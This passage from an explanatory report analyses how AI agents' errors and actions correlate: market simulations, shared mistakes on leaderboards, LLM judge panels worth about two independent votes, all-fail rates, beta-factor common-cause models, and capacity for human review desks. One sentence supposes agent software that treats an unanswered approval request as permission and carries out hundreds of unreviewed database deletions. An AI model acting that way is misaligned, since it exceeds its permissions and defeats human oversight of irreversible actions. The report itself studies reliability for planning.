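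The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. The study by Ross and colleagues has only one stock, so agents that share a view can't shift money between stocks and have to move the whole market. When Kohli feeds false pessimistic news to every provider for five days, the market falls by about 1.2% with one dominant provider and 1.3% with ten equal ones. The number of providers matters when the false news reaches only one of them. The market then falls by 1.05% if that provider serves 80% of agents and by 0.19% if it serves 10%.

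Kohli found that agents' actions predicted the falls they caused far better than providers' market shares did. The study generated 240 artificial economies with different settings and used the first half of each to forecast the agent-caused fall in the second half. An index combining the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in economies that hadn't been used to fit it, while provider concentration explained none. Volatility alone would also have been a poor warning, since it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. The index was tested in the same model that suggested it, so it might predict less well on real trading data. Still, the results support measuring what agents do as well as which models they use.

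### Fund investors that learn and investors that reason

Copies of one system don't always act together, even with identical instructions. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a bulletin on the European Central Bank's site that gives their views, not the bank's. They simulated investors who must decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do. If it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone withdraws. In between, staying is fine if the others stay and costly if they leave.

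Some of the investors used Q-learning, in which a program tries actions many times and keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each. These investors all withdrew together, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. Withdrawing always paid a little, while staying sometimes paid nothing because the fund defaulted. Each default during training lowered the programs' estimate of the value of staying, until they stopped trying it.

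The other investors were language models. They never withdrew when the economy was strong. In the middle range, some withdrew and some stayed, although they were identical and had received the same prompt. Anand and colleagues examined the written reasoning and found that the models had different expectations about what the others would do. Economic theory allows two outcomes in this range, everyone staying or everyone withdrawing, and the prompt gave no reason to prefer either.

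This game has a single moment of decision, so everyone who withdraws does so in the same window and the agent coincidence factor is 1 by construction. The participation share varies. For the Q-learning investors, it was 1 even in a strong economy. For the language models, it was 0 in a strong economy and between 0 and 1 in the middle range. Testing only one of the two designs would have given a misleading idea of how "AI investors" behave.

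The language models' disagreement was also easy to remove. When each model received a private, slightly inaccurate reading of the economy, their expectations became more similar and they took the same action. The different readings increased agreement because they were all estimates of the same economy, and each gave its model a reason to choose one outcome over the other. The Q-learning investors didn't respond to these readings. Adding random noise to each agent's opinions had a similar but milder effect in Kohli's simulation, making the agent-caused fall up to 12% larger. An operator who gives each agent slightly different information to spread out their actions should therefore count how many act at the same time, because the agents may act together more often.

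## Correlated errors and the effective number of independent agents

Few studies of AI models record when events happened. Most give several models the same questions and check whether they get the same ones wrong, so the questions take the place of the time windows. These tests are cheap to run and supply most of the evidence on how strongly AI models' behavior is correlated.

### Three measures of shared error

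Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions and each gets 30 wrong. They are both wrong on 17, and on 12 of those 17 they choose the same wrong answer. Researchers could describe this pair with at least three different numbers.

Agreement when both are wrong is 12/17, or 0.71. If each question has four options and the models pick wrong answers at random, they agree on a third of the questions they both get wrong. This measure ignores how often both models are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on only one question in a thousand, and give the same wrong answer to it, score 1.

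The correlation of error indicators ignores which wrong answer the models chose. Mark each question 1 if a model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and take the ordinary correlation between the two models' marks. If pA and pB are the error rates and pAB is the share of questions on which both are wrong, then

ρ = (pAB − pA·pB) ÷ √(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB)).

Here it is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.38.

Chance-corrected agreement has the form (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), and its value depends on how expected agreement is calculated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses only the questions that at least one model gets wrong, which would be 43 here. The pair gives the same wrong answer on 12 of them, so observed agreement is 0.28. Independent models with these error rates would both be wrong on 18% of such questions.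 Tieman and Markou multiply this by the chance that two wrong models pick the same answer, which they estimate for each question from the other models in their study. If that chance is one half, expected agreement is 0.09 and corrected agreement is 0.21. The correction matters because models with nothing else in common may choose the same tempting wrong answer.

### Shared errors on two leaderboards

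Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a Stanford one. When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Stanford questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the Stanford one agreed more often than this random baseline. The baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so it probably exaggerates how much the models have in common.

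The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Ratings have no single wrong answer, so the researchers correlated the models' residuals, each model's rating minus a person's. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from the person's errors. If the person scores a résumé too low, every model's residual for that résumé is too high, even if the models have nothing in common.

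More accurate models agreed more on their errors, including models from different companies. This could mean that the best models are becoming alike. It may also happen because two accurate models are both wrong mainly on the hardest questions, which may have the most tempting wrong answers.

### From a correlation to an effective number

Take N agents whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ. Dividing the variance formula for correlated homes by N² gives the variance of the agents' average error:

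σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

The average of M independent agents has variance σ²/M. The two are equal when

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This M is the effective number of independent agents. It equals N if ρ is 0 and 1 if ρ is 1. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.25 it stays below four however many agents are added. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the average is the share of agents that are wrong on a question, and its variance measures how much that share varies between questions.

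Survey statisticians have used the formula since the 1960s, because interviewing ten members of one family yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. Bara notes in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) that the formula is exact for normally distributed errors with equal variance and the same correlation between every pair. For yes-or-no errors, it matches the variance of the share of agents that fail, but not the rest of the distribution. Two groups can therefore have the same effective number but differ in how often all their agents fail together.

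### Nine judges worth about two

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade other models' work, and some use a panel of models in the hope that their errors will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's.

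The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the correlation of errors ran from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. The effective number is

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

with a ceiling of 1/0.391, or about 2.6, for any number of similar judges. Five judges already provide 1.96, so the last four add only 0.22. The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, but a method without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16.

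Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right on about 94%.

The effective number was also low in other conditions. It was 2.35 and 2.48 on two related sets of sentences, and 1.99 when the judges had to pick the better of two answers. Having the judges reason step by step before answering lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. For comparison, Kohli drew ten labels per item from the human answers and estimated that ten people were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones. That estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it leaves out any quirks that some of them share.

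*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) reports a similar figure on a commercial task. Seven models, each run with three prompts, served as 21 judges checking labels on Amazon product data. The average error correlation was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

### Hard questions and shared weaknesses

Even models with nothing in common will fail together if some questions are hard. To see how much of the correlation this could explain, Kohli sorted the items into three equal groups by how much the human labelers had disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors separately among the items in each group. Shuffling preserves each judge's error rate at each level of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.06, and no repetition came close to the observed 0.391.

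The test adjusts for difficulty only as measured by human disagreement, and only in three coarse steps. A sentence pair that people find easy but every model misreads therefore still counts as correlation between the models. The human majority is also a debatable standard for contested items, since two judges that both prefer a reasonable minority reading are both marked wrong. But this can't be the main reason the effective number is low, because it was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

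### The same curve as for homes

Fürst and colleagues' formula for the coincidence factor of correlated homes contains the same expression as the effective number:

c(N) = c∞ + (1 − c∞)√((1 + ρ(N − 1))/N).

The fraction under the root is 1 divided by the effective number, so

c(N) = c∞ + (1 − c∞)/√(effective number).

This is Rusck's formula for independent homes with the effective number in place of N, a simple rearrangement rather than a finding from either literature. Fifty homes with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of 4.6, and Rusck's formula for 4.6 homes gives a factor of 0.63, the same as before. For the nine judges, 1/√2.18 is 0.68, so the standard deviation of the share of judges in error is 68% of the standard deviation of a single judge's errors. For nine independent judges, it would be 33%.

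The two correlations are different quantities despite their shared algebra. A planner's ρ describes demand in the same hour, while Kohli's describes errors on the same question, regardless of when the models answer it. The correlation over time also depends on how often agents receive the same input at the same time.

Suppose that 1,000 instances each process one document per time window and that their errors have a correlation of 0.4 on a test. They all receive the same document in 5% of windows and unrelated documents in the rest. The correlation of their errors over time is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, which gives an effective number of 48, compared with 2.5 on the test. Yet the peak in simultaneous errors will almost certainly fall in a window with a shared document, when the errors are as correlated as on the test. An operator who planned for an effective number of 48 would therefore underestimate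 the peak, as would a utility that averaged demand on the evening after an outage with demand on ordinary evenings.

The correlation over time can also exceed the correlation measured in tests if agents exchange messages or depend on the same service. Error correlation doesn't measure how often agents take correct actions at the same time. If a thousand instances correctly reorder the same part at nine o'clock, they make no errors, but the warehouse still receives a thousand orders at once.

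### Copies of one model

The nine judges were all different models, but a company that runs thousands of agents will often run copies of one model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested copies in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, with their hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. In each of 18,000 missions, one agent did part of a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and then handed over to a second. A program that used no AI model checked whether each agent had broken a rule.

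The first agent always ran Mistral Small. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in 6,000, and a Google model in 6,000. The last column of the table applies the formula for the effective number to the published correlations.

| Second agent | Failure rates (first, second) | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
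| Same model | 39%, 37% | 90% | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Different model, same company | 39%, 51% | 74% | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Different company | 38%, 37% | 79% | 0.82 | 1.10 |

If the two copies failed independently at the rates in the first row, they would fail together on 14.6% of missions. They failed together on 36.3%, so a second copy that checks the first one's work would catch few of its failures.

In a handoff, a failure by the first agent can also cause the second to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the agents worked separately, without seeing one another's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still both failed on 83–85% of the missions on which at least one failed, so failures passed from one agent to the next probably explain only a small part of the 90%.

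Using a different model clearly reduced the association, but the pair was still equivalent to only 1.10–1.15 independent agents. The study's design may partly explain this low figure. All the missions came from six generators, and if one generator produces missions that every small model fails, any two such models will appear highly correlated. Each condition also used only one pair of models, so another pair might give quite different figures.

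In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested models on transcripts of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on hints from their teammates. Each simulated player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. Each model answered four times per game, with its usual randomness, and three separate answers stood in for three observers of the same teammate.

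Some teammates had received a hint, which was the only evidence about their convention. Single answers about these teammates were wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5. All three observers, which were copies of the same model, were wrong together 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9% with Opus. If Opus's errors had been independent, all three copies would have been wrong together only 0.15% of the time. Opus, the more accurate model, made far fewer errors, but all three copies shared most of them.

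By Beaumaster and Schrater's measure, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are worth 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus are worth 1.11. Their measure, unlike the variance formula, is the number of independent observers that would all be wrong together as often as the three copies are. For Opus, the variance formula gives nearly the same answer. Any two copies are both wrong at least as often as all three are, so the pairwise correlation is at least 0.75, and the three copies are worth at most 1.2 independent observers. Letting Opus reason for 13 times as long did not make it more accurate on these teammates or its copies more independent.

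Some of the shared errors arose because the copies had no evidence and fell back on the same default. When a teammate had received no hint, most samples named the convention that the prompt listed first. A fleet of agents could also default to the same option whenever their instructions leave a choice open.

Beaumaster and Schrater, unlike Kohli, attribute most of the association to shared difficulty. They fitted a statistical model in which the chance of an error depends only on the teammate's difficulty and the AI model's accuracy. It accounted for all the joint errors of GPT-5.4-mini and most of those of Opus, whose observers failed together 1.66 times as often as it predicted. The two studies may disagree mainly because they define difficulty differently. Beaumaster and Schrater estimate it from the AI models' own errors, so they count a weakness common to all the models as difficulty,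 whereas Kohli's test counts it as correlation. The label doesn't affect how many agents fail at once, but it matters for the remedy, because mixing models can help only with weaknesses that some of them lack.

Bara measured copies on a different task, in which one language model repeatedly read the same synthetic document and reported a quantity from it. The errors had a correlation of 0.719, so 32 reports were worth about 1.4 independent ones. When a program combined reports as if they were independent, its stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% of the time with 32. The extra reports made the range much narrower but not much more accurate.

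### Whether the provider matters

An operator who wants less correlated agents might buy models from several companies, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found clear evidence on both leaderboards that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on the Stanford ones. It was also about 2.2 points on the résumés, but with only 20 models that could have been chance.

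Among the nine judges, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs. However, only two pairs were from the same company, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Going from nine judges to seven would by itself have lowered it to about 2.09. The rest of the drop came from the higher average correlation among the remaining judges, about 0.44.

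Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that a model from another company would be less correlated with Mistral Small than a different Mistral model would. Their odds ratios showed no reliable difference between the two conditions. The odds ratio is the number of missions on which both agents failed times the number on which both succeeded, divided by the product of the number on which only the first failed and the number on which only the second failed. The researchers relied on it because unequal failure rates limit the correlation but not the odds ratio. The smaller Mistral model failed on 51% of missions and its partner on 39%, so their correlation cannot exceed 0.79. The plain correlations in the table, which suggest the opposite of the prediction, are therefore misleading.

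Scarinci and colleagues found that three models from different companies with one prompt were right on 91.8% of labels, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Each company supplied only one model, so this compares different models with copies of the same model and doesn't show whether it matters that the models come from different companies. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a developer, but they had too few pairs to detect a modest one.

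These results are compatible if sharing a company has a small effect that is detectable across hundreds of models but not across a handful. An operator would gain little from an effect that small, since the ceiling on the effective number is 2.3 at a correlation of 0.44 and 2.6 at 0.39. Sharing the model itself matters much more than sharing a company, and accuracy can also matter more. On the Stanford leaderboard, making both models one standard deviation more accurate raised their agreement on wrong answers by 13.5 points, about six times the effect of a shared company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which consists of open models, the company effect was slightly larger than the accuracy effect, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points.

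Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Kim and colleagues noticed that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. For these questions, an operator who bought both would in effect have had two copies of one model.

Comparing the models' output is therefore more informative than comparing their makers. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by measuring how much better a program compressed two models' writing when it could use patterns common to both. Across ten benchmarks, chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. The association remained after they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was weak, so an operator would still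 have to test any particular pair for shared errors.

### When a diversity score measures accuracy

Kim (2026; not the Kim of the leaderboard study) raises a more basic objection in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*. Some scores that researchers use to choose diverse groups of models mostly measure how accurate the models are. One is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Across all groups of three from a pool of 30 models, its rank correlation with the average error rate was 0.991, so ranking groups from most to least "diverse" by this score is almost the same as ranking them from least to most accurate.

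Part of the reason is arithmetic. For any two models,

average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets wrong.

If two models have an average error rate of 20% and are both wrong on 15% of questions, exactly one of them is wrong on 10%. At a fixed average accuracy, a higher share of common errors means less disagreement, so the two scores are not separate pieces of evidence.

Kim then compared five scores with the gain from majority voting, meaning the vote's accuracy minus that of the group's best member. Before any correction for the members' accuracy, groups with higher "diversity" seemed to gain less from voting, with a rank correlation of −0.65. The correlation was +0.34 after a correction and only +0.09 after a more flexible one. Only the share of questions that two members both get wrong kept the same direction of association throughout. Groups with more of these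 shared errors gained less, with a correlation of −0.43 in the main analysis and between about −0.2 and −0.6 in most variations, though it was near zero in a pool restricted to models from Chinese companies.

This objection applies less to the correlation used in the effective number, because that correlation subtracts the overlap that the two error rates alone would produce. The unequal failure rates of the two Mistral models show that the objection still applies to some extent. Comparisons of effective numbers should therefore include the error rates, just as a planner needs the individual peaks as well as the coincidence factor.

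A low effective number also does not determine whether a group will outperform a single agent. Voting beat the best member in only 10% of Kim's groups of three, and Kohli's nine judges together did no better than the best one. But the majority vote of Scarinci and colleagues' 21 judges, whose effective number was only 2.6, was more accurate than any single judge and was right on 95% of labels. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted most labels without human review whenever the majority agreed with them. An operator choosing between one agent and several should therefore compare their accuracy directly on the task they will do.

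## Failures shared by every agent, and the capacity to hold for them

The all-fail rate is the share of cases in which every agent in a group fails. It matters most when agents serve as backups for one another, because no backup is left when all of them fail. An operator can calculate it from error rates and correlations for two agents, but not for three or more. Larger groups with identical error rates and correlations, and so the same effective number of independent agents, can have very different all-fail rates.

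### Three agents with no correlation

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example with three agents that each fail half the time. Any two fail together in a quarter of cases, as often as two independent agents would, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The table shows three such groups. The first and last are Chen's, and the middle one has independent agents for comparison.

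| Agents that fail | Always an even number | Independent | Always an odd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only agent 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In the last column, agent 3 fails whenever agents 1 and 2 have the same outcome, and in the "even" column it fails whenever their outcomes differ. Those two outcomes together therefore determine the third. Either one alone gives no information about agent 3, so comparing agents in pairs cannot reveal the link.

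The all-fail rates are 0, 1/8 and 1/4. If one working agent is enough, the "even" group never fails, while the "odd" group fails in a quarter of cases. But if the operator takes a majority vote, the "even" group does worse, with a wrong majority in three-quarters of cases compared with a quarter for the "odd" group. The all-fail rate is therefore the right measure when agents serve as backups for one another, but not when they vote.

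### Questions that 67 models all got wrong

Real agents are unlikely to follow such tidy rules, so Chen measured the all-fail rate of 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 mathematics questions that all of them had answered, an all-fail rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0–8.1%). The best single model was right on 83.6% of the questions, and no method of choosing among the models' answers could be right on more than 94.8%.

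Chen then calculated the all-fail rate that the pairwise correlations would predict. The method gives each model a hidden score on every question and counts the model as wrong if its score is below a cutoff. The cutoffs are set so that each model's error rate matches its actual one. The scores follow a normal distribution, with correlations chosen so that pairs of models fail together as often as they did in the data. The predicted all-fail rate is the share of questions on which all 67 scores are below their cutoffs.

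The prediction was 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the 2.1% prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7–3.4.

The correlation between the invisible scores averaged 0.78, while the ordinary correlation between the models' right and wrong marks was only 0.53. An earlier version of the analysis used the ordinary correlation instead. This gave an expected shared-failure rate of 0.16%, so shared failures looked 32 times as common as expected. Chen corrected the mistake and warns that other studies of language models often make it.

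When Chen repeated the comparison on random subsets of the models, the gap between observation and prediction grew with the size of the subset. There is no gap for pairs, because the method matches them by design. We would expect this growth if every model fails some questions for a common reason. If 5% of questions are like this and the models otherwise fail independently, the all-fail rate never drops below 5%, however many models are added. In the normal model it falls towards zero, because with enough models at least one will score above its cutoff.

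The evidence for this is still thin. The study has one author, and the main result rests on 17 questions where the predictions imply seven or eight, an excess of about ten. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that solves it correctly counts as failing, and Chen does not report checking the 17 questions for such errors. Ten faulty questions would remove most of the excess. A grading program that misses correct answers in an unexpected form would have the same effect. Chen replaced the project's first grader, which had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

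A smaller test on programming problems is less likely to include faulty questions, because Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems that had a published solution the grader accepted. All 18 models failed on five of them, or 7.9%. That was about three times the rate predicted from the average correlation and 1.7 times the rate predicted from separate correlations. Five problems are too few to measure the gap between observed and predicted rates well, but the result makes it less likely that faulty questions explain the whole gap.

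The all-fail rate also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options, 18 models all failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Guessing explains part of the difference, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 52 models will nearly always be right by luck. A shared failure is also more likely among 18 models than among 52.

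The 12.7% also depends on how the free-response answers were graded. A panel of five language models marked them by majority vote. The rate falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 24.1% if all five must approve. Still, most deployed agents write their own answers or choose their own actions, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they all fail.

### The homogenization ratio

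An earlier measure is the homogenization ratio, which Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2022. It divides the observed all-fail rate by the rate that independent failures would produce. For the three groups in the table, the ratio is 0, 1 and 2.

The ratio is hard to compare between groups with different error rates. Suppose three copies of one model are each wrong on 30% of cases and all wrong on 15%. Independent copies would all be wrong on 2.7%, so the ratio is about 5.6. If three copies of a more accurate model are each wrong on 10% of cases and all wrong on 5%, independent copies would all be wrong on 0.1%, so the ratio is 50. An operator who chose the group with the lower ratio would get three times as many shared failures.

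A high ratio also doesn't require anything unusual about the AI models. Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model to their Hanabi tests that allows only for difficulty and accuracy, and it predicts that joint errors will be 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if errors were independent.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design safety equipment have a simple way to allow for shared failures. A factory might install three pressure sensors so that it can tolerate the loss of one, but a technician who miscalibrates all three defeats the purpose. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit K. N. Fleming with introducing the beta-factor model in 1975 and consider it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits the failure rate λ of each component into two parts:

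λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

A component can fail independently of the others or because of a common-cause event, which makes every component fail. The beta factor β is the fraction of one component's failures that have a common cause.

Suppose three agents each fail on 1% of cases and the beta factor is 10%. A common cause then makes all three fail on 0.1% of cases. All three fail for separate reasons on the same case less than once in a million cases, so the all-fail rate is almost exactly 0.1%, compared with one in a million for three fully independent agents. Adding a fourth agent subject to the same common cause would leave the rate at 0.1%.

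Chen uses the letter β for the all-fail rate, which is different from the beta factor. The beta factor is a share of one agent's failures (10% in this example), while the all-fail rate is a share of all cases (0.1%).

For industrial equipment, the international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, design and staff training. The answers determine the beta factor, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores behind these values seem arbitrary. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) also gives 1–10% as typical of well-designed backup equipment, with higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance.

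Copies of one AI model can share all of these. Bhardwaj and colleagues' published failure rates for two copies of Mistral Small correspond to a beta factor of about 0.93. Handoffs and hard missions may partly explain this high value, but even when the agents worked separately and used models from different companies, the odds ratio for failing together was about 18.5, compared with 1 for independent agents. An operator should therefore not borrow a beta factor of a few percent from industrial equipment without testing the agents.

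Estimates also differ depending on how close together in time failures must occur to count as common-cause. Rausand and Lundteigen quote a nuclear-industry definition that requires components to be in a failed state at the same time or within a short time of one another, and a NASA definition that covers a whole mission. A third definition excludes cascades, in which one failure causes the next. Under that definition, a mistake that spreads through agents' messages would not count as a common-cause failure, although it could put load on the same reviewers or services.

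### A beta factor for three language-model agents

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the beta-factor model to three agents that read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency. The agents, which ran on different models, each listed the official hazard statements for a substance, and a program kept every statement that a majority listed. On substances with several hazard statements, the best agent made no errors in 70 runs, while the other two failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70.

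The researchers write γ for the common-cause fraction and apply it to the best agent's failures. They tried values of γ from 0 to 1 rather than estimating it from data. Across that range, the upper bound on the whole system's failure rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%, and the lower bound stayed at about 3.5%.

This effect is small because γ covers only failures common to all three agents. These cannot be more frequent than the best agent's failures, and its estimated failure rate was at most 3.6%. Most of the estimated risk came from the two weaker agents failing together and outvoting the best one. The model treats those failures as independent, so it leaves out any weakness that only those two share.

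The test data contain little information about a shared weakness. If the two weaker agents had failed independently, both would have been expected to fail in about three runs, but they never failed in the same run. However, the study used only nine substances, and each agent's failures were concentrated on a few of them, so the lack of overlap could easily be chance.

The step that combines the answers can also be a common cause of failure. If the voting program failed on 5% of cases, the system would fail on at least 5% however many agents voted. In the experiment, the only wrong result came after a server error removed one agent's answer. The other two then had to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard statement.

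### When only some of the agents fail

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause affects every component. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that this assumption can be too cautious, because often only some components fail. The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely introduced in 1977, allows for this. It assumes that shocks occur at random and that each component fails in a shock with probability p, independently of the others.

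With three components and p = 0.2, all three fail in 0.8% of shocks, and two or more fail in 10.4%. With 1,000 agents and the same p, about 200 would fail in each shock. To estimate how often shocks occur, an engineer also has to count those in which nothing fails, which people rarely notice or record.

Causes with good records can be modeled separately. Engineers often do this for power failures and human errors, and use the beta factor only for the remaining causes. An operator could do the same for outages of an online service that all its agents call, since the dates of past outages are usually known.

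Theoretical work on groups of agents often assumes that either all agents share an outcome or none do. For example, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) assumes that all agents have the same outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. The correlation determines the all-fail rate in this model only because of that assumption.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses a similar model to compare many parallel agents with one agent that thinks for longer. If each agent fails with probability ε, the probability that all of them fail can't fall below ρε. With ε at 10% and ρ at 0.4, this limit is 4%. A single agent that cuts its error rate to 3% by thinking longer would then beat any number of parallel agents, even if someone always picks the best of their answers.

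### A review desk for 1,000 agents

Suppose 1,000 agents work around the clock and each sends a case to human reviewers in 2% of hours. The reviewers then receive an average of 20 cases an hour. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. To cover three standard deviations above the average, as in Rusck's formula for homes, the reviewers need capacity for about 33 cases an hour.

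Now suppose that in one hour in 1,000, something makes every agent send a case. It might be a faulty update or a confusing document that reaches all of them. To keep the average at 2%, each agent sends a case in about 1.9% of the other hours. Two given agents both send one in about 0.136% of hours, compared with 0.04% if they were independent, so their correlation is

ρ = (0.00136 − 0.0004)/(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.049.

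With this correlation, the formula for correlated homes gives a standard deviation of about 31 cases, so three standard deviations above the average is about 114 cases an hour. But the desk almost never receives close to 114. It receives about 19 cases in nearly every hour, and 1,000 in about nine hours a year. Capacity for 114 is more than three times what the desk needs in an ordinary hour and about a ninth of what it needs when all the agents send a case.

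A planner with perfect records could do even worse by designing for a percentile. The 99.87th percentile leaves out the highest 0.13% of hours, and the hours with 1,000 cases make up only 0.1%, so the planner would provide room for about 35 cases. A short trial could also mislead, since 30 days of data have a 49% chance of containing no hour with 1,000 cases.

This example doesn't require unusually strong dependence. The common event accounts for 0.1 of the 2 percentage points, so the beta factor is 5%, in the middle of the range for well-designed industrial equipment. A planner who multiplied the 2% by this beta factor would correctly find that all 1,000 agents send a case in 0.1% of hours. The same correlation gives 114 or 1,000 cases, depending on whether the planner assumes a normal distribution or an event that affects every agent.

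### The cost of holding capacity

How many reviewers the desk needs depends on how long a case can wait. Suppose that a reviewer handles 12 cases an hour and costs $30 an hour, and that each position needs someone around the clock. If the agents return to their ordinary rate after the bad hour, the desk clears the backlog as follows:

| Positions | Cases an hour | Time to clear the backlog | Cost a year |
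|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 58 hours | $0.8 million |
| 10 | 120 | 10 hours | $2.6 million |
| 22 | 264 | 4 hours | $5.8 million |
| 84 | 1,008 | 1 hour | $22.1 million |

A reviewer who is always busy costs $2.50 a case. A reviewer who is needed for only one hour in every 1,000 costs $30,000 in wages for every 12 cases, or $2,500 a case. Keeping that reviewer on staff makes sense only if a prompt review is worth about $2,500 more than a late one.

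Cable designers face a similar choice with short circuits, which can drive a current far above what the customers would draw. Making every cable thick enough to carry that current indefinitely would be very expensive, so they fit a fuse, which melts and disconnects the line. This protects the cable, but the customers lose their supply until someone replaces the fuse.

The review desk could have a cutoff that pauses the agents once more than 60 cases arrive within an hour. Independent agents would almost never send that many, so false alarms would be rare. If one faulty update caused all the cases, a reviewer might need to examine only a few before someone fixed the update and withdrew the rest. The cutoff would be harder to set if common events affected only 3% of the agents at a time, because each event would add 30 cases to the usual 19.

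A cutoff is safe only if a paused agent does no harm. An agent that needs permission to delete a database can wait, unless its software treats an hour without an answer as approval. In that case, the overload at the desk causes hundreds of unreviewed deletions. Capacity is better when the surge is real work that cannot wait. If each agent watches a different hospital patient and a power cut triggers every alarm, pausing the agents leaves the patients without help. The planner should then assume a coincidence factor of 1 and provide the capacity, or find another way to protect the patients.

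### Service limits and markets

For an online service, the capacity is the number of requests it can process, and the cutoff is a rate limit, which rejects any requests above a set number. Suppose a service accepts 100 requests a minute and 1,000 agents each send one at the same moment. The service rejects 900. If every rejected agent tries again exactly a minute later, the service rejects 800 of those, and so on. The agents need ten minutes and 5,500 requests to get 1,000 accepted. Random delays spread over ten minutes would avoid most of the repeated requests, for the same reason they help when power returns after an outage.

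Separate limits can keep a fault from stopping unrelated work. Electricity networks have fuses on individual branches, so a short circuit can cut power to one street without affecting the rest of the town. An operator of AI agents could likewise set a separate limit for each customer or type of task. But if the same faulty model serves every customer and task, all the limits may trip at once.

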